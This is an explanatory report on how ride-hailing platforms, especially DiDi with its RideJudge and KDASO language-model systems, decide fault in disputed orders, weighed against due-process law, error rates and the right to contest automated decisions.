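# Automated fault decisions on ride-hailing and delivery platforms: fairness, appeals and due process

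## How a disputed order becomes a penalty, and what a fair procedure requires

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms are companies whose apps match customers with drivers and couriers, take the payment and keep a record of each trip. When an order fails, somebody has to bear the cost. The passenger may owe a cancellation fee, the driver may lose a fare, or the courier may have to pay for a meal that never arrived. The platform usually decides who bears it, under rules the platform wrote. This decision is called a fault determination, and its outcome, such as "driver at fault" or "driver not at fault", is called a verdict. The penalty that follows can be a few dollars, a deduction from earnings, lost points or fewer orders. The heaviest penalty is deactivation, which removes a worker's or customer's access to the app. A suspension removes it temporarily.

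### One cancelled ride

In an invented but ordinary case, a driver accepts a request at 6:02 p.m. and heads for a passenger outside a railway station. At 6:11 the app shows the car at the pickup point. The driver calls once, gets no answer, and cancels at 6:17, choosing "passenger did not appear" from a menu. The passenger reports that she stood there the whole time and saw no car.

Wu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication*, define a disputed order as any order that either side cancels "abnormally". The platform must decide who was at fault in every one. They describe the file used for this at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company where several of them work. It records where the driver accepted the order, the pickup point, the destination and a profile of each party. During the trip, the system adds how long the car stood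 still and how far it strayed from the planned route. The file also includes codes for the cancellation reason, the text of complaints and appeals, and a map showing the driver's actual path over the planned one. Other platforms may also hold call logs and in-app messages.

The file's record of the event contains errors. Wu and colleagues imitate the effect of tall buildings on GPS signals when they generate artificial trips to train DiDi's adjudication model. They shift each GPS point by a random error of roughly 10 to 15 metres, which is enough to put a car on the wrong side of a road.

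The software then applies the platform's rule. Suppose the rule lets a driver cancel without penalty after waiting five minutes at the pickup point, and makes the passenger pay $5. The timestamps show a six-minute wait, so the decision depends on whether the driver was at the pickup point. The software finds that the GPS trace stayed within, say, 50 metres of it and returns "driver not at fault", and the platform charges the passenger's card. She can file an internal appeal, which asks the platform to reconsider its own decision. In principle she can also seek external review from a body the platform does not control, such as a court, but few people sue over $5.

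Many rules cannot be reduced to a distance and a time limit. *KDASO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another paper from DiDi and Nanjing University, gives the example of a passenger who complains of a detour. An experienced human adjudicator counts the detours, then considers whether the pickup point lies at an intersection and whether traffic was jammed. The written instruction does not specify what evidence to look for, so the adjudicator relies on experience. If software decides the case, someone has to specify the evidence in advance, or the program will use criteria nobody chose.

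### Why platforms automate, and what their verdicts settle

The most obvious reason platforms automate fault decisions is volume. Wu and colleagues say that the growth in rides has made manual review intractable. Speed matters too, since a driver wants the next order and a stranded passenger wants another car. Safety reports are even more urgent. If a passenger says that the driver is drunk, the platform cannot wait until morning to respond.

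Cheng and colleagues describe a recent fraud called "virtual displacement", in which a driver accepts an order and uses a portable device to fake the car's GPS position, making it jump several kilometres. The driver claims to have arrived on time, blames the passenger for not appearing and collects compensation. DiDi's existing rules did not detect the pattern and cleared the driver. So the passenger at the station may well be telling the truth. Automation can help detect such fraud, because software can compare thousands of orders and find a pattern that no single reviewer would notice, but it relies on the same location data that the fraudster has falsified.

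Cheng and colleagues group ride disputes with legal charges as "liability adjudication" and test one system on both. The two are very different in law, though combining them may make sense as engineering. A court applies public law, can compel evidence and works to a known burden of proof, whereas a platform applies its own terms, chooses its own threshold of proof and may have a financial interest in the outcome. A driver who cancels because a passenger refuses to wear a seat belt could be at fault under a crude cancellation rule without having broken any legal duty. The platform's decision settles only what happens inside the app, so a driver it clears after a crash can still lose in court.

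### Two kinds of error

A wrongful verdict (a false positive) is a finding of fault against someone who was not at fault. A missed fault (a false negative) is a finding of no fault for someone who was at fault. In a dispute between two people, one mistake is often both. For example, if the driver at the station faked his position, blaming the passenger both misses his fault and wrongly charges her.

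Three rates describe how a system errs. Precision is the share of "at fault" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of people truly at fault whom the system finds at fault. The false positive rate is the share of people *not* at fault whom the system finds at fault. The counts below come from an invented example of 10,000 cancelled orders in which 1,000 drivers were truly at fault. Software gives each driver a score, and the platform chooses the score above which it finds a driver at fault.

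| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At fault, found at fault | 800 | 600 |
| At fault, cleared (missed faults) | 200 | 400 |
| Not at fault, found at fault (wrongful verdicts) | 450 | 90 |
| Not at fault, cleared | 8,550 | 8,910 |
| Precision | 64% | 87% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |

At the lower threshold, 450 of the 1,250 drivers found at fault (36%) did nothing wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 5%. Innocent drivers outnumber guilty ones nine to one, so a small share of them makes up a large share of the drivers found at fault. A platform that advertises a low false positive rate may therefore be penalising many drivers wrongly.

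Raising the threshold spares 360 innocent drivers but lets 200 more guilty ones go. This reduces total harm if a wrongful verdict does more than about 0.56 times (200 divided by 360) as much harm as a missed fault. For a $5 fee, the two harms are probably close, so the higher threshold is better. For a credible report of assault, a missed fault could be many times worse, and a platform might defensibly choose the lower threshold, at least for a short suspension. Only better evidence can reduce both errors together.

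Real systems can fall at the extremes of this scale. Wu and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on difficult orders that drivers had cancelled. Every driver it classified as at fault was at fault (100% precision), but it missed about nine in ten at-fault drivers (9.6% recall). Its overall accuracy was still 71%, presumably because most drivers in the set were not at fault. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to which people a system's errors harm.

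### The elements of due process

Any model will get some fault decisions wrong, and the person wrongly blamed needs a way to show it. Due process is the legal term for fair procedure before or soon after a penalty. One influential list of requirements comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency could cut off welfare payments. As Justice Powell (1976) summarised it in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to confront adverse witnesses and argue in person, a lawyer if wanted, an impartial decision-maker, a decision based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and a statement of the reasons for that decision. Judge Henry Friendly drew up a similar list in 1975, which Ballotpedia reproduces; it includes the right to know the opposing evidence and to call witnesses.

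A cancelled ride doesn't warrant a trial, but the lists can be reduced to six elements, each of which can be used to test any platform.

| Element | Test |
|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the accusation before the penalty, or promptly afterwards where waiting would be dangerous. |
| Reasons | The notice names the order, the rule and the facts that, in the platform's view, broke it. |
| Access to the evidence | The person can see the GPS trace, messages or report behind the verdict, less whatever would expose someone to harm. |
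| Hearing | The person can answer with facts and arguments, and someone with power to change the verdict considers them. |
| Impartial decider | The reviewer did not make the first verdict, gains nothing by upholding it and may overrule the software. |
| Remedy | A person who wins gets back access, money and standing, including what they lost while waiting. |

Suppose the passenger at the station gets a message that reads "You were charged $5 because you did not meet your driver." She has been notified, but only after the charge, and given only part of the reason. Without the GPS trace, she cannot point out that the car was across the road, so in an appeal she can only repeat that she was there.

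### How much process: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency, relying on his answers to a questionnaire and on medical reports, told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing. The agency stopped the payments anyway, and he sued, arguing that he was entitled to a full hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him, with two justices dissenting. Powell's opinion set out three factors for deciding how much process a government body owes:

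1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would cost.

On the first factor, Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that a recipient who eventually won would get full back pay. He also gave weight to how long a wrongful deprivation might last, and conceded that a hearing decision took more than a year. On the second, he thought medical reports were suited to a decision on paper, whereas welfare cases often depend on whether a witness is believable. Eldridge's representative could also see the whole file. On the third, Powell considered the cost of extra hearings and of paying ineligible people while they waited, money that could come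 "out of the pockets of the deserving".

The opinion also discusses the share of appeals that succeed, a statistic that platforms and their critics both like to quote. Eldridge's supporters said that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government put the figure at 3.3%, and both were correct. The first figure covered only people who had persisted to a late stage of appeal, while the second was a share of all terminations and left out mistakes the agency had corrected early. Powell treated such figures as relevant but not controlling. A high reversal rate might mean that the initial decisions are poor, or only that the people who appeal have strong cases.

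Judge Richard Posner has described the test as minimising the sum of two costs, that of mistakes and that of procedure. Put this way, a safeguard is worth having when the harm of a wrongful penalty, multiplied by the drop in the chance of one, exceeds what the safeguard costs per case. (The Court itself gave no formula, and Powell wrote that financial cost alone does not decide the matter.)

The same calculation can be applied to a $5 cancellation fee, again with invented figures. If 36% of fees are wrong and a human check before each charge would catch half of those, the check saves people an average of 90 cents per fee. If it takes ten minutes of somebody's time and costs $4, it is not worth it. The small fee does justify clear reasons, a look at the evidence and a quick refund on a plausible complaint, since these cost little and the platform can repay the whole loss. The calculation changes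 if fees accumulate, or if each fault decision also lowers a driver's priority for orders.

Permanent deactivation gives a very different result. Suppose a driver takes home $800 a week and needs six weeks to find equivalent work, a loss of $4,800. A hearing that costs $240 pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wrongful deactivation by five percentage points. The driver may also have a car loan and no comparable app to work for. The evidence is often one person's word against another's, and Powell thought written procedure was weakest in that situation. Back pay made a later hearing acceptable in Eldridge's case, but the driver gets none if the platform merely restores the account.

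### Should companies owe the same?

*Mathews* does not bind Uber or DiDi, because the Due Process Clause constrains only "governmental decisions", in Powell's words, that deprive people of liberty or property. Eldridge's benefits counted as property because a statute created the entitlement. A driver whose contract lets the company end it at will arguably has no such property interest.

There are also arguments beyond the constitutional text against requiring platforms to provide due process. A company may ordinarily choose whom it deals with, and a driver who dislikes one platform's appeals can try another. Riders and other drivers will pay for extra procedure through fares and commissions. Powell himself, quoting Justice Frankfurter, warned against transplanting courtroom procedure wholesale into government agencies, and a private firm resembles a court even less than an agency does.

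Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, observed that the belief that people about to suffer a loss have a right to know why and to respond had spread to many areas of life where no constitutional rule requires it. English courts long applied the right to be heard, and the rule against bias, to clubs and trade associations as well as public bodies. Competition does not reliably correct firms' mistakes either. D'Onfro (2021), in *Error-Resilient Consumer Contracts*, found that firms still struggle to bill customers accurately despite heavy regulation, and that customers bear the harm. On consent, *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects the idea that vulnerable people may sign away basic rights because a calculation predicts they will be better off.

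The argument for platform duties seems strongest where a platform supplies most of a person's income and has few rivals, and rather weak where the penalty is an occasional fee. Either way, it is an argument for legislation, because a driver cannot use *Mathews* to get an account back.

### The theory of contestability

Contestability is the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, answer them and have the decision changed. *Challenging the Machine* treats it as a constitutional requirement for government decisions, with people having a right to know why a decision was made and a chance to object, suited to their capacities. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) provides a scale for measuring contestability with more than twenty quantitative criteria.

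Much of this thinking goes back to 2008, when the law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, examined the software that US agencies used to cut off benefits and keep people off aeroplanes. She found notices that gave hardly any reasons and systems that kept no record of which rule they had applied. Programmers had also changed the law while translating it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients that the law did not allow. Hearings were a poor remedy because hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right, which Citron called automation bias. Unlike a financial stake, this bias does not disqualify an officer.

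Her strongest argument is that a court applying *Mathews* to a single case weighs the full cost of an expert who can examine the software against the benefit to one claimant. But once the expert finds a flaw and a programmer fixes it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. A $50,000 audit of a platform's software would be absurd for one $5 fee, but if it removes a flaw that wrongly charges a hundred passengers a day that fee, it pays for itself in a hundred days. Cheng and colleagues stress that adjudication rules become outdated as fraud and disputes change, so a repair on a platform may not last as long as one to a benefits program, which weakens the argument somewhat.

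Citron asked agencies to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, to test systems before launch and after each change of policy, and to publish the code, with exceptions for public safety. She also asked them to train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain any reliance on the software. She would keep software out of some decisions altogether. A speed limit is suited to automation because it is a rule that fixes the outcome beforehand, whereas "reasonable speed in the circumstances" is a standard that needs judgement. By that measure, software can apply a five-minute waiting time, but it should not decide whether a detour was "excessive" or whether to excuse a driver who says a child was ill.

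Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued in *The Right to Contest AI* that American proposals relied on audits and risk management, which examine systems as a whole, and neglected the person with a grievance. They also wanted individuals to have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, that would apply to private companies as well as the state. European data protection law already contains such a right for "solely automated" decisions, a phrase whose meaning drivers and platforms have disputed in court. Kaminski and Urban classify these rights in two ways. The law may fix the procedure in advance (for example, seven days to appeal and fourteen to answer) or set a standard, such as an "effective" chance to contest, to be interpreted later. It may also cover only procedure or add substantive rights. This second distinction matters a great deal to drivers, because a perfect hearing is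 of little use if the contract permits deactivation for any reason. A just-cause standard permits it only for a proven and sufficiently serious reason.

### Cost, gaming and danger

Cost is the usual objection to appeals, and the two calculations above suggest that it is a strong one for fees and a weak one for deactivation. Human review may also fail to make decisions more accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. If so, the value of a safeguard under the second *Mathews* factor could be negative. A reviewer who merely second-guesses a score may well do worse than the score, but this concern is weaker when the reviewer receives evidence the software never had, such as dashcam footage or a repair bill. Written appeals can also be inadequate. *Goldberg* rejected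 written submissions for welfare recipients partly because many could not write effectively, and a small text box in an app has the same drawback for a driver working in a second language.

The second worry is that people who know the rules will game them. *The Right to Game AI-Systems* argues that gaming can be a legitimate form of contestation in insurance, health and welfare. That may hold for a claimant facing an insurer, but it is much less convincing for a driver with a GPS spoofer, who gains at a passenger's expense. A better answer is to tell drivers what they need to know, which is the rule (wait five minutes at the pickup point) and the evidence in their own case, and to keep confidential which statistical signs of spoofing the platform looks for. In some cases the sign of fraud is itself the evidence, so the platform can't disclose one and withhold the other. The least bad arrangement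 then seems to be an independent reviewer who can see the confidential part.

Due process has never required leaving a violent driver on the road while everyone prepares for a hearing. This matters because danger to passengers is the hardest objection to hearings before deactivation. In *Bell v. Burson*, an earlier case on suspending driving licences that Powell cited, the hearing before suspension had only to establish probable cause that the driver was at fault, and the full question of liability could wait. A platform could likewise suspend a driver at once on a credible report, disclose the substance of the accusation without identifying the accuser, and decide within days whether to make the removal permanent. The harm to an innocent driver would then depend mostly on how long the suspension lasted. Paying suspended drivers during the inquiry would shift that cost to the platform, but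 Powell foresaw that if payments continue until the hearing, nearly everyone will ask for one, and the money will be hard to recover from those who lose.

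## How DiDi's models decide who was at fault

In 2026, researchers at DiDi and Nanjing University published two designs for software that settles disputed rides. RideJudge, which Wu and colleagues presented in March, is a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) trained to judge an order from its text and a map of the trip. KDASO, which Cheng and colleagues published later, leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites the rules the model applies.

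The researchers do not report that either system decides live orders by itself. Wu and colleagues tested RideJudge only on past orders, but DiDi has added 40% of the rules KDASO generated to the company's rulebook after staff checked them. Cheng and colleagues compare KDASO with the automated system DiDi already had for four of the five types of dispute they studied, but they do not describe that system's design. A summary of Didi Tech's *Governance Algorithms for O2O Ride-Hailing Platforms*, an undated engineering post, describes a DiDi system that combined written rules with decision trees and neural networks.

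### Degrees of fault

Wu and colleagues rank the possible verdicts by level of liability. They do not publish the number of levels, but they report results on whether the driver was at fault at all and whether the driver acted maliciously. Cheng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "ordinary liability" and "bad faith misconduct". A driver who misses a turn and arrives late might fall under ordinary liability, while one who fakes their location to collect a no-show fee acts in bad faith. The level presumably affects the penalty.

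The person who cancels a ride may not be the one at fault. DiDi's *how completion rate cr works*, a help page for Australian drivers, lists three situations in which a rider's cancellation can count against the driver: the driver was late, made too little progress towards the pickup point, or started the trip before the rider was in the car. A low completion rate can lead to a suspension. Deciding whether a driver made enough progress requires looking at the route, and RideJudge's training begins with this step.

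### Teaching a model to read a route

General vision models learn mostly from photographs and do badly on maps that compare a driven route with a planned one. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models given only the text usually did better than general vision models also given the map. So the researchers first taught their model what different kinds of driving look like.

They generated the lessons with a program. It picks two places in a large Chinese city and gets a route between them from a commercial navigation service, as a chain of coordinates with turn-by-turn instructions. Small random errors in the coordinates turn this into the trace of a driver who followed the route. Other recipes produce misconduct:

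- For a detour, the program picks an intersection, turns 90 degrees to one side of the planned direction and places a point off the route. The navigation service then finds a way to that point and on to the destination.
- For wrong-way driving, the program aims roughly backwards, at 150 to 210 degrees from the planned direction, and adds a short stretch of road.
- For a driver who leaves after arriving, the program completes the route to the pickup point, then chooses a random place beyond a set distance and sends the car there.

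Wu and colleagues took each map's caption from the navigation instructions, which gave them 12,585 map-caption pairs. The captions should contain few errors because the program created every deviation.

The maps cannot show why a driver took a detour. Wu and colleagues call their synthetic detour "unintentional", but a driver padding the fare could take the same route as one avoiding a closed road. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection in Ride Hailing* (2025) describes drivers who deliberately take long routes to raise the fare, and some who coordinate with others to create traffic that justifies the longer way. An unusual route can raise suspicion, but confirming or ruling out fraud takes other evidence, such as traffic data, messages or the driver's other trips.

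### Questions about the map

The model also has to learn how to get from facts to a verdict. Wu and colleagues produced worked examples by having two language models, the Adjudicator and the Visual Analyst, exchange messages about past orders. The Adjudicator has the order's text and the rules but not the map, so it has to send questions to the Visual Analyst, which has the map. The exchange can last up to eight turns. For the passenger at the railway station, the Adjudicator might send a question about whether the car stopped at the pickup point, and the Analyst's reply might be that the path ends on the opposite side of the road.

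The first two models are separate because a model given all the evidence at once may produce a false visual detail that fits its conclusion. The Adjudicator has to request the specific fact that a rule requires. A third model, the Reasoning Refiner, then condenses the exchange into four parts: a summary of the order, the facts from the map, the applicable rule and the verdict.

This exchange happens only while the researchers prepare training data. The finished RideJudge is a single model trained to write the four-part text, so no separate Analyst examines the map when RideJudge judges a new order.

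The worked examples also start from a known verdict, because the instructions require the Adjudicator to match the one a human annotator gave. Wu and colleagues discarded every example that ended with a different verdict, along with every order that DiDi's records marked as ambiguous, and kept 14,582. If the annotator was wrong, the model learns to justify a wrong verdict fluently. Without the ambiguous orders, it also gets no practice at recognising cases that the evidence does not settle.

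### Choosing rules and precedents

DiDi's rulebook is too long for the model to process at once, so Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier for each rule to predict whether it applies to a given order, using data such as the time, location and cancellation code, plus the text of complaints and appeals. They tried three versions of each classifier and kept the one with the highest recall, because omitting the rule that governs a case does more harm than including an irrelevant one.

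The system then looks up the four earlier orders whose text most resembles the new one, and a language model summarises how DiDi decided them. The match covers figures in the text, such as how long the car stood still, but ignores the map, so an earlier order may read like the new one even though the car took a different path. Past mistakes can also carry over. If DiDi wrongly blamed the passenger in all four earlier orders, the summary will point towards blaming the passenger in the new one.

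### Three stages of training and a graded reward

Wu and colleagues trained RideJudge in three stages. They first trained the visual part of the model on the synthetic maps, then the language part on the worked examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a case, receives a score and adjusts towards the answers that score well. For this stage they used about 2,000 orders on which the model gave the correct verdict in between 20% and 80% of ten attempts, because it would learn little from cases it nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

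The score for each attempt is

R = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × F

where F rewards the correct output format and A rewards the verdict. A is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if the output is not a valid liability level. If the verdict is a valid level but the wrong one, A equals *d*, a partial credit that depends on how far apart the two levels are.

Wu and colleagues do not publish *d*, so a worked example needs an assumption. Suppose there are three levels (not at fault, ordinary fault, malicious) and *d* is 1 minus half the number of levels between the verdict and the truth. For a driver who really was malicious, and an answer in the correct format, the scores are:

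| Model's verdict | Levels away | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Not at fault | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The partial credit matters because the training method compares several attempts at the same case, here five. Suppose all five are wrong, with two returning "ordinary fault" and three returning "not at fault". Without partial credit, all five would score 0.2 and training would not favour any of them. With the graded reward, the average is 0.36. The two "ordinary fault" verdicts, which are closer to the correct one, score above that average and the other three score below it, so training moves the model towards the more serious verdict. On appealed orders, replacing the graded reward with plain right-or-wrong scoring cut accuracy from about 92% to 71%.

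Under the assumed *d*, calling an innocent driver ordinarily at fault scores 0.6, the same as calling a malicious driver ordinarily at fault. Both mistakes are equally far from the correct verdict on the scale, but the first penalises somebody who did nothing wrong. DiDi could choose a *d* that gives less credit for wrongful verdicts, which would fit its stated preference for precision, but Wu and colleagues do not discuss this.

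### GPS spoofing and rules that go out of date

Training on past verdicts works only while new disputes resemble old ones. Cheng and colleagues' main counterexample is "virtual displacement", in which a driver fakes arrival at the pickup point. A waiting-time rule would fail here because the false location makes the car appear to have arrived on time and waited at the pickup point for five minutes. Since no passenger got in, the record meets every condition of the rule.

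Cheng and colleagues write that this fraud became feasible only recently, as precise dual-mode GPS devices spread, but faking a position is much older. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver will accept a stronger counterfeit signal. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (2018) put the cost of the necessary hardware at under $100. *Quantifying the Tradeoff Between Cybersecurity and Location Privacy* (2021) mentions Uber drivers in Nigeria who altered their GPS traces with open-source apps to lengthen trips and inflate fares. The 2025 survey of ride-hailing fraud also reports spoofing apps in many regions.

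Perhaps only the particular device, or its use to collect compensation for a no-show, is new at DiDi. The rulebook therefore seems to have fallen behind at least partly because people are slow to notice a pattern and write a rule for it. Writing rules faster would help whether or not the fraud is new.

A useful rule against spoofing also needs evidence that the driver has not falsified. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) proposes checking a reported position against the phone's motion sensors and its measured distances from nearby signal sources. This needs no extra hardware, but it works only where there are enough signals. If the sensors recorded no movement while the phone's GPS position jumped four kilometres, a platform would have good grounds to disregard the supposed arrival, but it could apply such a rule only if it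 had kept the sensor data.

### How KDASO writes and updates rules

Cheng and colleagues call each written rule a "skill", which consists of the conditions for applying it, the steps for checking them and the resulting verdict. In one example, the passenger is liable if the driver waited at least five minutes and there is no valid record of communication. KDASO turns all the evidence into text, so, unlike RideJudge, it does not use a map image.

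An advantage of changing rules instead of retraining a model is that a person can read the change. Cheng and colleagues also argue that a model trained for one kind of dispute follows fixed patterns and adapts poorly when someone edits its rules. Their evidence is thin. On orders that passengers had cancelled, a general model using KDASO's rules had a precision about one percentage point higher than DiDi's specialised system, a difference close to the margin of error.

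KDASO starts from a batch of recent orders that people have already judged. For a given order, it finds the four most similar ones and prompts a language model to explain how the verdicts follow from the evidence, then to write a rule. It uses a few orders because a rule based on one might reflect a coincidence, such as the driver having cancelled on a Tuesday, and thousands would not fit into the model's input. Cheng and colleagues tried one to five similar orders and got the best results with four.

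KDASO then discards the new rule as an invention of the language model unless it reproduces the human verdict in at least one order from the batch. This is an easy test, especially since the rule came from the same batch. KDASO also applies a stricter check against the existing rules. If an old and a new rule give opposite verdicts on the same order, KDASO keeps whichever is more accurate on the orders that both cover. If neither is more accurate, the language model merges them. If the two rules agree, KDASO keeps the older one because it has passed earlier rounds.

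Merging rules can fix a gap in an old one. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the passenger is at fault under an old rule after a five-minute wait, but some drivers had ignored the passenger's messages during it. Under the merged rule, the passenger is at fault only if there was also no valid communication.

A language model may misapply a rule that a human expert understands, so KDASO also refines the wording. It runs each rule several times on a sample order and measures how closely the model's written reasoning matches the human expert's. If the match is too weak, the language model rewrites the rule as explicit steps and KDASO tests it again, up to 20 times. The five-minute rule becomes two steps: check the arrival and the length of the wait, then look for messages or calls.

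The required degree of resemblance affects who gets blamed. According to Cheng and colleagues, a very strict setting produces rules that join many conditions with "and", so anyone is rarely found liable, while a loose setting produces rules that join them with "or", so meeting one or two is enough for a finding of fault. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that matching an expert's wording can divert attention from whether the rule's logic is sound.

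The last step is choosing which rules to use. Cheng and colleagues found that the more rules a language model received, the larger the share it ignored. KDASO therefore trains a small classifier for each rule, much as RideJudge does, and gives the language model only the rules likely to apply, with direct matches first. This cut the average input from about 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 7,000.

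Cheng and colleagues ran the whole cycle on appealed cancellations from August to December 2025, with 3,000 orders a month. They began with 75 rules written by people.

| Month | New rules generated | Merged | Dropped | Rules in total | Average used per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 12 | 4 | 5 | 78 | 12 |
| September | 15 | 4 | 6 | 83 | 13 |
| October | 8 | 3 | 5 | 83 | 13 |
| November | 6 | 1 | 4 | 84 | 12 |
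| December | 6 | 2 | 3 | 85 | 13 |

KDASO generated 47 rules, merged 14 of them and dropped 23, leaving ten additions. Cheng and colleagues tested each month's rules on the following month's orders, and performance improved over the period. They take the falling number of new rules as a sign that disputes change slowly and the rulebook is settling. It could also mean that KDASO had already found most of the patterns it can find. No human reviewed the rules during the experiment, so the final 85 are not DiDi's live rulebook.

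The experiment also doesn't show that KDASO can discover a fraud that everyone has missed. KDASO learns from human verdicts, so if the adjudicators cleared every driver who faked a position, the four most similar orders will all show an innocent driver and an absent passenger, and the new rule will repeat the mistake. Somebody has to recognise the fraud in at least a few cases first. After that, KDASO could turn those cases into a rule much sooner than a yearly revision of the rulebook would.

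### A driver who says there was nowhere to park

Cheng and colleagues constructed an example to compare a human expert, a general language model and KDASO. A driver accepts an order, cancels about a minute later and reports being "unable to reach or park at passenger pickup point". The map does mark the pickup point as a no-parking zone. They don't give the distances, so suppose the car was 5 km away and the limit for this class of service is 2 km.

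DiDi's general instructions allow certain excuses, including a no-parking zone or a breakdown, only if the driver mentioned them in a report, call or message. This driver did, so the adjudicator has to examine the claim. The expert and the general model look at much the same record:

| Evidence | Human expert | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's report | A claim without a photo or sensor data to support it | Enough to raise the no-parking exemption |
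| Map of the pickup point | Shows a legal ban on parking but no physical obstruction | Confirms the driver's reason |
| Route and distance | The car was beyond the limit, never came near and never stopped | The driver probably noticed the ban while planning the route |
| Calls and messages | None, so no sign that the driver tried to arrange another spot | Not discussed |
| Time before cancelling | Not discussed | A quick, reasonable response to the problem |
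| Driver's next trip | Completed soon afterwards, which rules out a breakdown | Irrelevant to a no-parking claim |
| Verdict | Driver at fault | Driver not at fault |

The disagreement is over which rule takes priority. The general model applies an exemption that mainly requires the pickup point to be in a no-parking zone and the driver to have been willing to collect the passenger. The map shows that parking was banned. The model infers willingness from the quick cancellation and prompt report, which is generous to the driver, since one who wanted a better order would have behaved the same way.

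The expert applies a rule called "Failure to Reach Pickup Point", which covers cases where the distance exceeds the limit and the route shows no approach. The rule overrides any excuse that rests only on the driver's word. Because the driver was 5 km away and had not approached, the expert finds the driver at fault without considering willingness. The general model identified that the car had not reached the pickup point but treated this as something to explain rather than as grounds for fault. It may have missed the priority rule among dozens of others, a problem that KDASO's selection of rules should reduce. KDASO reaches the same verdict as the expert by nearly the same steps.

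The expert's verdict follows DiDi's rules, but parts of the reasoning are open to challenge. A parking ban exists whether the driver is 5 km away or at the kerb, and a driver who knows the street would gain nothing by going there to photograph the sign. The driver's next trip rules out a breakdown, but the driver never claimed one, so the general model correctly disregarded that trip. The missing messages are better evidence, because a driver who wanted the fare could have asked the passenger to walk round the corner, and this one apparently didn't. That alone makes the verdict defensible, though an honest driver would need to know beforehand that DiDi expects a message.

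### Review before a rule goes live

Before DiDi uses a rule from KDASO, its governance team checks that the rule is logically sound and consistent with company policy, and may shorten it or merge it with others. Cheng and colleagues write that DiDi also tests new rules for unequal effects on different groups and gives public notice before they take effect.

The reviewers remove many rules that would find someone liable, especially where the evidence is weak or the boundary is vague, because DiDi would rather miss a fault than blame an innocent person. This works well when clearing a driver harms nobody else. But in a dispute over a no-show, removing a rule that would have blamed the driver may leave the passenger with the charge.

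Cheng and colleagues estimate that a human expert takes an hour to read 100 cases and extract five valid rules, while KDASO processes 3,000 cases in the same time and generates 30 candidate rules. If 40% of those passed review, KDASO would supply 12 usable rules an hour, not counting the reviewers' time. In the monthly experiment, the same number of cases yielded only 6 to 15 new rules, well below the estimated 30, so the advantage may be smaller than estimated. KDASO could be more useful for disputes that have no rules yet. Rules it derived from appeals also improved most results on ordinary driver and passenger cancellations, and DiDi could adapt them in the same way for a new type of order.

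In another pair of constructed examples, a human-written rule covers drivers who repeatedly fail to answer a passenger's calls. It excuses the driver if the passenger was late, the pickup location was wrong, a third party caused the cancellation, or the driver had no signal or has a documented hearing impairment. One of KDASO's versions follows almost the same steps but excuses a hearing-impaired driver only with "prior disclosure". The human-written rule would clear a deaf driver who has the documents but never told DiDi, while the generated rule would find that driver at fault. Reviewers could easily miss the change because the extra condition makes the rule look more careful.

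## How often DiDi's models err, and what their explanations are worth

Wu and colleagues tested RideJudge on about 2,700 cancelled orders, and its verdict matched that of DiDi's annotators in 88.41% of them. Whether that is good enough depends on how the verdicts differed in the other 300 or so, because calling an honest driver malicious does far more damage than excusing a late one.

### RideJudge on three sets of hard orders

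The test orders came in three sets. In one, 1,007 drivers had formally appealed DiDi's initial verdict. The other two consisted of reserved rides, 453 that the driver cancelled and 1,249 that the passenger cancelled. Wu and colleagues picked difficult orders for all three sets, so the error rate across all of DiDi's orders is probably lower than in these tests.

The published results are percentages, but only certain whole numbers fit them. The last three columns below give driver counts worked out this way, so the counts may be off by a driver or two. These columns describe RideJudge-8B, the larger of two versions.

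| Test set | Orders | Same verdict as annotators | Drivers at fault | Wrongful verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver appeals | 1,007 | 91.86% | 577 | 31 | 7% |
| Cancelled by driver | 453 | 83.55% | 135 | 33 | 10% |
| Cancelled by passenger | 1,249 | 87.40% | 325 | 30 | 3% |

RideJudge-8B's weakest result was on its most serious verdict, "malicious". On orders that drivers had cancelled, only 41.86% of these verdicts were correct, which is consistent with 18 out of 43. If so, the software caught 18 of the 19 malicious drivers but wrongly called 25 others malicious. Some of those 25 may have been at fault without being malicious, but the published figures don't separate them from drivers who did nothing wrong. With so few cases, the true share of correct verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from just under 30% to nearly 60%, and even the top of that range would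 be a poor basis for removing a driver from the app.

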